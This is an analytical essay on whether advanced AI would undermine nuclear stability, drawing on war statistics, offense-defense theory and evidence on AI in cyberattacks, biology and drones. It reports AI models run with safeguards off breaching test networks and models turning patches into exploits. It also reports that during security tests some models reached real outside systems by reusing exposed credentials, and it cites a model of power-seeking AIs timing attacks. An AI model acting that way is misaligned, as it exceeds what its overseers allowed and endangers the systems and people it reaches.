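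Researchers disagree partly over how to measure war deaths. A decline is easier to find when they divide deaths by world population, which approximates one person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects that this amounts to assuming that a larger Canadian population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

None of these counts isolates wars between nuclear powers, which is a bigger problem for judging deterrence. Clauset suggests that peace among the mostly European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total flat. The risk of war between nuclear powers could therefore have fallen even though the total did not. Likewise, the drop in conventional wars that Spagat and colleagues found could have happened without any change in the risk of war between Washington and Moscow.

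The assumption of a constant yearly rate is also open to doubt. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) reports that the gaps between conflicts follow a power law too. That could be because the risk between two states falls as their peace lengthens, in which case Laplace's rule is too pessimistic about old rivals who have stayed at peace. But the same pattern would appear if some pairs of states were more peaceful than others from the start.

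### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

Europe had long periods of peace before nuclear weapons existed. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was plainly in decline. He pointed to nearly forty years of peace that had only recently ended. Europe's great powers also went 43 years without fighting each other between the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871 and 1914.

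John Lewis Gaddis, the historian who named the long peace in a 1986 article, attributed it only partly to nuclear weapons. He also credited the simplicity of a two-sided rivalry and the spy satellites that let each side watch the other. A Foreign Affairs essay on the postwar order quotes his view that the states of the time "lucked into" a system that no one had designed.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, attributed more of the peace to the weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that leaders often misjudge how a conventional war will go, but can hardly misjudge what a few warheads would do to their cities. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with its results would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. He compared a major conventional war to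 jumping from a fifth-floor window and a nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor. The second is worse, but sensible people avoid both.

If Waltz is right, the nuclear peace will last only while retaliation stays credible, so an AI that could find every missile would end it. Such an AI would matter less if Mueller is right. But the peace he describes requires powers that are content with what they have, and a government may not be content while it watches a rival build superintelligence.

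Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent war. In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states and reported results implying that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* (Bell and Miller, 2013) traced the size of this effect to a computational error that had inflated it by a factor of several million. Their full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

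This result also has limits. Today's nine nuclear-armed states form only 36 pairs, most of which have little to fight over, so adding or removing one war can change it. *Does the bomb really embolden?* criticizes Bell and Miller for pooling all pairs of states as if they were alike, and finds a robust deterrent effect with other methods. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the field's mixed results to researchers neglecting indirect conflicts. Together, the studies rule out the multi-million figure but leave a moderate effect quite possible.

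Even proof that nuclear weapons kept the peace would not show that the nuclear forces were safe. In Trager's model (*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because governments that fear any fight could turn nuclear also avoid small ones. Dangerously fragile forces may therefore explain some of the quiet decades.

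### Near misses, limited wars and missing witnesses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small signaling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts, the captain considered firing it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, objected. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller says avoiding war depended on one person's decision on that submarine. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. That November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 led the Soviet Union to put some forces on alert, though historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was.

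Multiplying the number of near misses by the chance that each would have led to war, then dividing by the number of years, gives an expected annual rate of war. Ten near misses with a 5 percent chance each make 0.5 expected wars in 81 years, or 0.6 percent a year, and the chance of avoiding war in all ten is about 60 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, the rate would be 2.5 percent a year and the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be only 11 percent. The peace is therefore some evidence against the highest estimates of how likely each near miss was to lead to war.

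Both inputs are uncertain. Archives may contain undisclosed incidents, which would raise the count. Stories about one calm officer can exaggerate the danger, since Petrov did not command any missiles and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on the Ussuri River in March 1969. India and Pakistan fought for over two months in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days. All three conflicts stayed far below all-out war.

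It is hard to know how reassuring that restraint is. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the following year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Nuclear weapons may make wars between states that have them less likely to escalate than other wars. The three clashes are consistent with this, but they were few and short.

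There is also a problem of missing witnesses. Suppose the chance of a major-power war since 1945 was 50 percent, and that such a war would have left nobody able to study the record with probability c. Among the histories in which researchers survive, the share with a clean record is

1 / (2 − c)

Suppose the chance of war over some period is 50 percent. The chance that surviving researchers look back on a period without war is then 50 percent if every war leaves researchers alive, but 91 percent if nine wars in ten would leave none. A clean record is therefore weakest as evidence about the most lethal wars. Correcting for this probably makes little difference to the long peace as a whole, because a conventional war or a limited nuclear one would have left plenty of historians. It matters much more when an author uses the same 81 years since 1945 to argue that a war of extinction is unlikely.

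### Whether the record applies to powers with advanced AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that its software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably.

Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that much of its use does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry, as well as failures to learn from. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one account that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead could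 well be rejected for a similar reason. On the same account, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

This is a good reason to borrow the concepts, as the first-strike test earlier does. It doesn't support assuming that war would be as rare, because the low rate of war would carry over only if the conditions behind it did.

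One of those conditions was that each side could tell roughly what weapons the other had. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces within weeks of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe that the American monopoly was over. According to the essay, superintelligence is unlikely to produce an equivalent signal, so a government might not know when a rival had developed it, or even when it had done so itself. The essay also describes the danger that a misaligned AI might have goals of its own, which a nuclear warhead does not.

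The same essay gives a reason to expect slower change, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that broadly useful technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies. If armies adopt AI at that pace, governments would have time to adapt, as they did when missiles replaced bombers. But superintelligence might speed up its own adoption, so a reader should check which pace of adoption a scenario is based on.

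| Cold War condition | How it helped | Whether an AI future keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow technical change | Each side had years to answer a new weapon | Doubtful, unless armies adopt AI slowly |
| Visible weapons | Test detection and satellites limited surprise | Kept for missiles and large data centers, mostly lost for software |
| Mostly two sides | Each government had one main rival to watch | Lost in scenarios with three or more comparable powers |
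| Survivable forces | A first strike could not prevent retaliation | Open, and it needs its own check |
| Human deciders | People could doubt an alarm and wait | Kept on paper, since Washington and Beijing have promised human control over nuclear decisions |

The Cold War did not have all of these from the start. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949, and Soviet long-range forces were still limited in 1962, so mature deterrence has lasted for fewer than 81 years.

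A rough way to allow for the differences is to count each past year as only a fraction w of a relevant year. The upper bound then becomes 3/(81w) and the Laplace estimate 1/(81w + 2). These are 7.4 and 2.4 percent a year if each past year counts as half a relevant year, and about 15 and 4.5 percent if it counts as a quarter. As w shrinks further, the Laplace estimate depends increasingly on its starting assumption, and a high figure then reflects a lack of evidence more than a known danger.

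Asking which part of the Cold War a scenario resembles may be more informative. The years from 1945 to 1962 had fast technical change, unequal forces and untested command systems, much like the transition to superintelligence in *AI 2027*. They also included the Korean War and the Cuban Missile Crisis. If Korea is counted as the only war in those 17 years, Laplace's rule gives a yearly probability of war of 2/19, or about 10.5 percent. The period is too short to support a precise forecast, and choosing it because it was dangerous biases the estimate upward. But an author who relies on the full 81 years should explain why the transition would look more like the 1970s than the 1950s.

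## Measuring whether attack or defense has the advantage

Scenario authors often claim that AI will favor attackers or defenders without naming an attacker, target, goal or budget, which makes the claim impossible to test. The same weapons can also favor attack under one definition of advantage and defense under another, so readers need to know what an author is measuring before looking at the evidence.

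### Stating a testable claim

Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. One is whether attack or defense costs more, which matters most for arms races. The other is whether, given the forces that already exist, a state does better to strike first or to wait, which matters most in crises. The answers can differ because burying missiles in concrete may be cheap compared with building weapons to destroy them, but until the concrete is poured, whoever fires first has an advantage.

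*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance only in terms of spending, as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has $10 billion of forces in place and an attacker would need $30 billion of forces to beat them, the ratio is 3:1, which favors defense. The paper treats the advantage of striking first separately. Ellsberg's test is a better way to assess that advantage.

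The ratio can change as the defender spends more. For example, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall. They also object that the usual ratio treats an attack as either a success or a failure, when many attacks succeed in part or only with some probability. They therefore use two measures. One compares the defender's spending with the least an attacker must spend to expect a chosen degree of success, and the other is the success an attacker can expect at a given ratio of spending. Their ratio divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's, so a high number in their paper favors attack, and figures from different authors can't be compared without checking which ratio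 each uses.

A testable claim needs four things:

- a named attacker and defender
- the attacker's goal, and how much of it counts as success
- what each side spends, and in what units
- a date or period

The claim "AI favors offense in cyberspace" could be made specific enough to test by restating it as "in 2030, a country spending $1 billion a year could black out its rival's capital for a week, even if the rival spent $3 billion a year on protecting the grid." An exercise on a copy of the grid could show that this is false.

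### Whether a technology has a balance of its own

Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful idea. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, modern artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. On the conventional view, railroads and tanks helped attackers by making armies more mobile, while greater firepower helped defenders. In his later book *War and the Engineers*, he repeatedly found that mobility could serve defensive goals too, and that armies and governments found ways around firepower. He accepts that technology "can occasionally favor offense or defense", but concludes that beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

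Jervis had already given examples of weapons that are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Tanks led the German breakthrough in the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated reserve of French tanks would have been the best way to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without antiaircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio does not require anyone to call a weapon offensive, so this objection, though a good one, does not apply to it. The ratio depends on who the opponents are and what the attacker's goal is. The Course Correct, a blog, illustrates this in a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with three invented countries, keeping the attacker's army the same in every case. Countryland must spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to take half of its territory, a ratio of 3:1. Taking all of it might require only equal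 spending, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everywhere. Countryland needs to spend only half as much as Stateground, which has long exposed coasts.

The ratio changes again if Nationplace attacks Countryland, and the essay supposes it is then 1:6. Countryland needs $30 billion to attack successfully for every $10 billion Nationplace spends on defense, but $60 billion to defend itself for every $10 billion Nationplace spends on attack. Countryland may therefore find attack cheaper than defense, even though Nationplace's defenses are strong. Assessing a pair of rivals therefore requires a ratio for each direction of attack.

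Anyone who claims that a technology favors attack or defense should also specify how armies would use it. Damon Coletta, reviewing Lieber's *War and the Engineers* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objects that Lieber separates equipment from organization and doctrine. German tanks succeeded in 1940 partly because the army had spent years between the wars reorganizing and experimenting. Two countries with the same AI could likewise differ in organization and doctrine, and so in what they achieve with it.

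Even a well-measured ratio does not predict war by itself. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thought the historical record clearly confirmed that wars are more common when conquest is easy. Fearon's 1997 draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, calls the European evidence "decidedly mixed". Fearon also suggested that easy conquest may make the results of war less predictable, which could deter cautious leaders. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states must then arm heavily to keep the peace and any wars are large. When attackers have a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less destructive. Such a war can still end a multipolar world.

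### Why survivable nuclear weapons protect a state

Jervis argued in 1978 that a second-strike force, which can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, protects its owner about as well as a strong defense would, and that both sides can have one at once. He therefore called the result a triumph of deterrence rather than of offense, even though nuclear weapons seem to be the extreme case of offensive advantage because a defender cannot stop a large missile attack. Deterrence was also cheap. The United States then spent less than 1 percent of its national output on deterring a direct attack, and either side could cancel its rival's spending on first-strike weapons by spending much less on protecting its own retaliatory force.

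A system that shields cities from missiles is usually called defensive, but it has an offensive effect if its owner can attack more safely because of it. A scenario that uses cheap missile defense as proof that AI has made the world defense-dominant may therefore have the effect on stability backwards.

Between nuclear powers, the relevant ratio is the cost of destroying or blocking a second-strike force to the cost of keeping enough of it safe. Suppose a rival spends $1 billion on drones that hunt submarines, and the defender could cancel their effect by spending $200 million on decoys and quieter engines. The ratio is then 5:1 in the defender's favor, even though its cities are still just as exposed.

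### When both sides invest more

AI may let both sides do more without much changing the methods of attack and defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that, in that case, growing investment can favor the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten sectors, each with room for 10,000 attacking troops, and each defender at the point of attack stops two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has 10,000 troops, the attacker sends them all to one sector, meets 1,000 defenders, and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, it attacks two sectors and gets 12,000 through. With 40,000 on each side, the figure falls back to 8,000, and with 50,000 nobody gets through, because every sector has 5,000 defenders. The attacker benefits from thinly held sectors until both armies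 are large enough for the defender to hold every sector in strength.

Whether attack or defense has the advantage depends on surprise. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a long deception campaign so that Germany would spread its forces over many possible landing sites. If Germany had known where the Allies would land, it could have concentrated its forces there.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

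A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a system with 100 flaws, and suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds 100·p on average, and the defender has missed a share 1 − p of those, which leaves 100·p·(1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
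| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 10% |

As both sides' tools improve, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of the flaws, and the defender benefits after that. The last column is the one to use when a single flaw is enough to do the damage. By that measure, a defender who finds 90 percent of the flaws is hardly safer than one who finds 10 percent, and the attacker still has a better than even chance against a defender who finds 99 percent.

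The model explicitly assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until it has found every flaw. It also implicitly assumes that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it. The table further assumes that both sides have equal skill and make equal effort.

Slow repairs greatly help the attacker. If each side independently finds 90 of 100 flaws but the defender has fixed only 60 of those it found, the attacker has 36 usable flaws instead of 9. New code also helps the attacker, so the defender benefits in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than developers add them. Similar tools help the defender. If both sides' AI systems tend to notice the same flaws, the defender will already know about more of the attacker's discoveries, and if the two lists are identical, the attacker has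 nothing to use once the defender finishes its repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

They expect the same rise and fall wherever four conditions hold. Fully protecting any one point must stop attacks there, and the defender must be able to afford full protection everywhere. If the defender spends less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack must achieve something if it gets through at one point, and fail if it gets through at none.

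Missile defense probably can't provide full protection at an affordable price. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship or city cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them, partly because they would get in one another's way. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 80 percent of the time, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 200 out of 1,000. So if both sides expand their arsenals at the same rate, the attacker benefits, however large those arsenals already are. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might be different, since defensive drones can hover and coordinate to fill the air around a target, but they call this far from certain.

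### When the defender starts late

In the flaw example, both sides search at the same time with equally good tools. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, drop that assumption in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several. Their actors are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the reasoning about time also applies to states with AI. In the simplest version, the leader's attack succeeds if

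attack time < lag + defense time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defense time is how long the follower needs to prepare against it. The lag is how far the follower is behind the leader. If attack time and defense time are equal, the follower still loses because it starts later.

In one example, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the defense takes 3 and the lag is 15. If the units are days, the defense is ready on day 18, well before the attack. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up research equally on both sides.

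| Case | Attack time (days) | Defense time | Lag | Defense ready on day | Chance that the attack comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 3 | 15 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Research twice as fast, same lag | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Research ten times as fast, same lag | 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 15.3 | over 99.9% |
| Research ten times as fast, lag also a tenth | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3% |

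The chances are calculated with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's method, which treats the attack time, the defense time and the lag as normally distributed. In the original case, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use standard deviations of 3 days for the attack, 1 day for the defense and 3 days for the lag. The other rows reduce each standard deviation in proportion to the corresponding average time.

Defense takes a tenth as long as attack in every row, and the follower still loses in two of them. Faster research shortens the attack by many days and the defense by only a few, while the follower's late start stays the same. If research speeds up by a factor of k and the lag does not change, the attack comes first when

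k > (attack time − defense time) / lag

Here that is 27/15, or 1.8. Any larger speed-up removes the protection that the follower had.

So it matters why the follower is behind. Faster research may shorten the lag if the follower is behind only in research, but it may not help at all if the follower is waiting for a chip factory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a larger number of AI projects tends to shorten the lag, while sudden jumps in capability can lengthen it.

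The simple model describes a more dangerous situation than a nuclear-armed state faces. It assumes that a successful attack disables the victim permanently and that a finished defense stops every later attack. A nuclear power has a retaliatory force before the AI race begins, so its lag matters only when it must counter a new threat to that force, such as a better submarine sensor. In a fuller version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leader weigh the consequences of failure, and they find that it will almost always attack unless a failed attack brings a substantial penalty. Retaliation with surviving nuclear weapons would be such a penalty.

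### Common errors

Averaging across domains can hide a decisive weakness. In The Course Correct's example, Countryland builds walls along its borders, and its overall balance with Nationplace improves to 3:1 in favor of defense. But Stateground has secret biological weapons, which it had not used because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that risk, so the balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes 1:50 in favor of attack. The ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which seems to favor defense. The geometric mean, which The Course Correct uses while acknowledging that the right method is an open question, is about 1:4 in favor of attack. Neither average shows that one of Countryland's neighbors can now destroy it. Similarly, excellent cyber defenses do not compensate for submarines that a rival can find. The balance to look for is the worst one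 among those that could deprive a state of its deterrent.

An analysis that gives both sides the same technology can easily leave out the time between one side getting it and the other. Suppose software has 100 flaws, each side finds them independently, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not. If a new AI tool raises the share each side finds from 50 to 90 percent, usable flaws fall from 25 to 9 once both sides have it. If the attacker gets the tool a month before the defender, it has 45 usable flaws during that month. If the defender gets it first, the attacker has only 5. So even if AI favors defense in the long run, a country could still lose while its attacker has the tool and it does not.

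The most serious error, at least for judging nuclear stability, is mistaking a damaging attack for a disarming one. Those 45 flaws might let an attacker shut down power stations and banks, but a nuclear rival could still retaliate unless some of the flaws gave access to its weapons, its commanders or the links between them. Huntley, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, argues that national policymakers should ask how cyber technology changes the balance in a state's whole military posture.

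Ellsberg's test shows how much the error can matter. If nuclear devastation is a hundred times as bad as victory is good, and there is a 10 percent chance that the rival strikes first, attacking is better than waiting only when the chance of success is above about 89 percent. Success here means disarming the rival. A cyberattack might have a 95 percent chance of blacking out the rival's cities but only a 1 percent chance of stopping its missiles. Someone who puts 95 percent into the test will conclude that attacking is better than waiting, but the correct figure is 1 percent.

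## Which side AI favors in cyberspace, biology and drone warfare

Writers most often expect AI to favor the attacker in cyberspace, biology and drone warfare. Evidence on cyberspace is plentiful and mostly from 2026. Evidence on biology consists largely of laboratory trials and expert judgment, and evidence on drones comes mainly from Ukraine, where people still did most of the flying. In each field, the effect on nuclear stability depends on whether an attack could disarm a major power or only hurt it.

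### The cyberattacks of fall 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software meant for testing defenses with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers. But they exploit old weaknesses and are easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

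Japan has the clearest numbers. Companies there must report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 2,094 reports from April 1 to October 16, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Monthly reports stayed below 200 from April to June. There were 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, an increase from about 10 a day to about 52.

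These figures may overstate the rise in separate attacks, since one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. They also leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the published counts do not show how many.

The British evidence is only weeks old. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, but by November 3 experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

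### What the best models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the simulation, then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success at $168.

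No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test is good evidence that AI can move through a fairly well-protected office network on its own, but it does not show whether AI could stay hidden in a live one.

Criminals and weaker states get these abilities later. On an index of cyber test results from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in July, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

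The lag gives defenders time to prepare for attacks by criminals, but not by a government that can already use the closed models. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, Barry's estimate also roughly indicates how far America's publicly known models lead China's in cyber skill. Either country may have stronger models that outsiders have not tested.

### Why slow patching is so costly

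In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that AI will do the most harm to "trailing-edge organizations", those with old software, few security staff and slow repairs. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many such organizations have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets.

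AI removes that protection by making low-value targets profitable to attack. Suppose a break-in has a 5 percent chance of earning $10,000, so an attempt is worth $500 on average. An attacker who must pay $2,000 for skilled labor would lose money on the average attempt, but could make a profit using AI that costs $168 per attempt.

AI also shortens the time between when a fix is published and when the first attack occurs. A published fix reveals where the flaw was. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Human experts have typically needed about three weeks to turn a flaw into an attack, according to research that Murphy and Stone cite. The table compares those three weeks with an attack that takes one day to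 build.

| Days taken to install a fix | Days exposed if an attack takes 21 days to build | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 13 |
| 60 | 39 | 59 |

Organizations that install fixes within two weeks have lost all the protection they once had, although the slowest are still the most exposed. The NCSC now asks organizations to fix internet-facing systems within hours.

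Some small organizations run critical infrastructure, so their slow repairs can become a national weakness. In 2022, before capable AI agents existed, criminal hackers' attacks on Costa Rica's government led it to declare a national emergency. A rival state with better tools could do much more damage to civilian life without involving missiles.

### What defenders gain in cyberspace

The same skills help defenders find flaws first. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google says developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. By fall 2026 the Linux project, which maintains the core of many operating systems, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

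The case of HAWK shows how much the timing of a flaw's discovery matters. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would divide that work by about 18 billion billion.

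The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery helped defenders. If a hostile government had found the same weakness after adoption and kept it secret, it might have been able to forge signatures for years.

Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. It means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI agents that write machine-checked proofs should greatly reduce that labor. Murphy and Stone accept that well-equipped companies may benefit, but most companies depend on old software that is unlikely to be rewritten soon.

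Proving that software is secure also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The evidence so far suggests that AI gives attackers an advantage against slow organizations, but it is mixed for the best-run ones.

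None of these attacks disabled a nuclear weapon. Retaliation depends on relatively few systems, so a state can isolate and verify them, which it cannot do for every hospital. It may not have done so, however, for the networks that carry launch orders.

### Why a disease is a poor disarming weapon

Specialists often think attack has the advantage in biology. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) rate biology "strongly offense dominant", though they call their ratings speculative. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment or vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. AI can speed up the research more easily than the manufacturing or the persuasion.

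The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Direct evidence of such help is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, and the trial tested beginners, whereas a government can employ experienced scientists.

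Speed is the main problem for a government trying to disarm a rival with a disease. A counterforce strike has to disable weapons before anyone can fire them, and a disease takes days at least. It also leaves missiles undamaged and may not reach submarine crews already on patrol. In 2020 Covid-19 infected about 1,270 of the roughly 4,800 people aboard the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and kept the ship in Guam for about two months. The loss was serious but did not remove America's ability to retaliate.

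The disease could also return to the attacker's own population. In Ellsberg's test, this reduces G, the gain from a successful strike. If victory adds 1 and the attacker's own epidemic subtracts 2, even complete success leaves the attacker worse off than peace. Vaccinating its population beforehand might reduce the harm, but would be hard to hide. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, warning of "potentially uncontrollable consequences".

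Biology therefore threatens a multipolar world mainly through terrorist groups or misaligned AIs, which retaliation may not deter, and through outbreaks that two nuclear powers could blame on each other when neither caused them.

### What Ukraine shows about drones

Small attack drones are cheap, but they often miss. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimates that tactical drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to and destruction of Russian equipment. It also reports that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets.

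Jakub Jajcay, who served with a drone unit in Ukraine, gives similar figures in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). About 43 percent of his unit's flights hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 percent counting requests the unit had to turn down. At $500 a drone, each hit costs about $1,200 at a 43 percent success rate and $2,500 at 20 percent. A hit doesn't always destroy the target, but even if destroying a $3 million tank takes ten hits at $2,500 each, the drones cost only $25,000.

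Drones have mostly helped the defender on the ground, because attacking troops and vehicles have to leave cover. Jones and McCabe (2026), in *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, found that Russia's main offensives had advanced by an average of only 15 to 70 meters a day. At 70 meters a day, an army needs about two weeks to gain a kilometer. Mines, trenches and artillery also slowed the advance, so the slow pace is only partly due to drones.

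Long-range drones help an attacker who wants to hurt cities. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* (2025), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the price of a Russian Shahed drone at about $35,000. About one in ten hit its target, so each hit cost about $350,000. The defender's cost depends on which interceptor it uses. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, more than 100 times as much as the drone. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender spends an average of $6,000 for each Shahed it stops.

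These results reflect cheap production and human piloting more than AI. Onboard AI can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link. If that raised the hit rate from 30 to 80 percent, a $500 drone's cost per hit would fall from about $1,700 to $600. AI could also improve interceptor drones, so it would not necessarily favor the attacker.

One drone attack did damage nuclear-capable forces. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and struck bombers at several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. The attack supports Wohlstetter's old warning that bombers are vulnerable on the ground. It did not threaten Russia's missile silos or its submarines at sea, and Ukraine needed about 18 months to prepare it.

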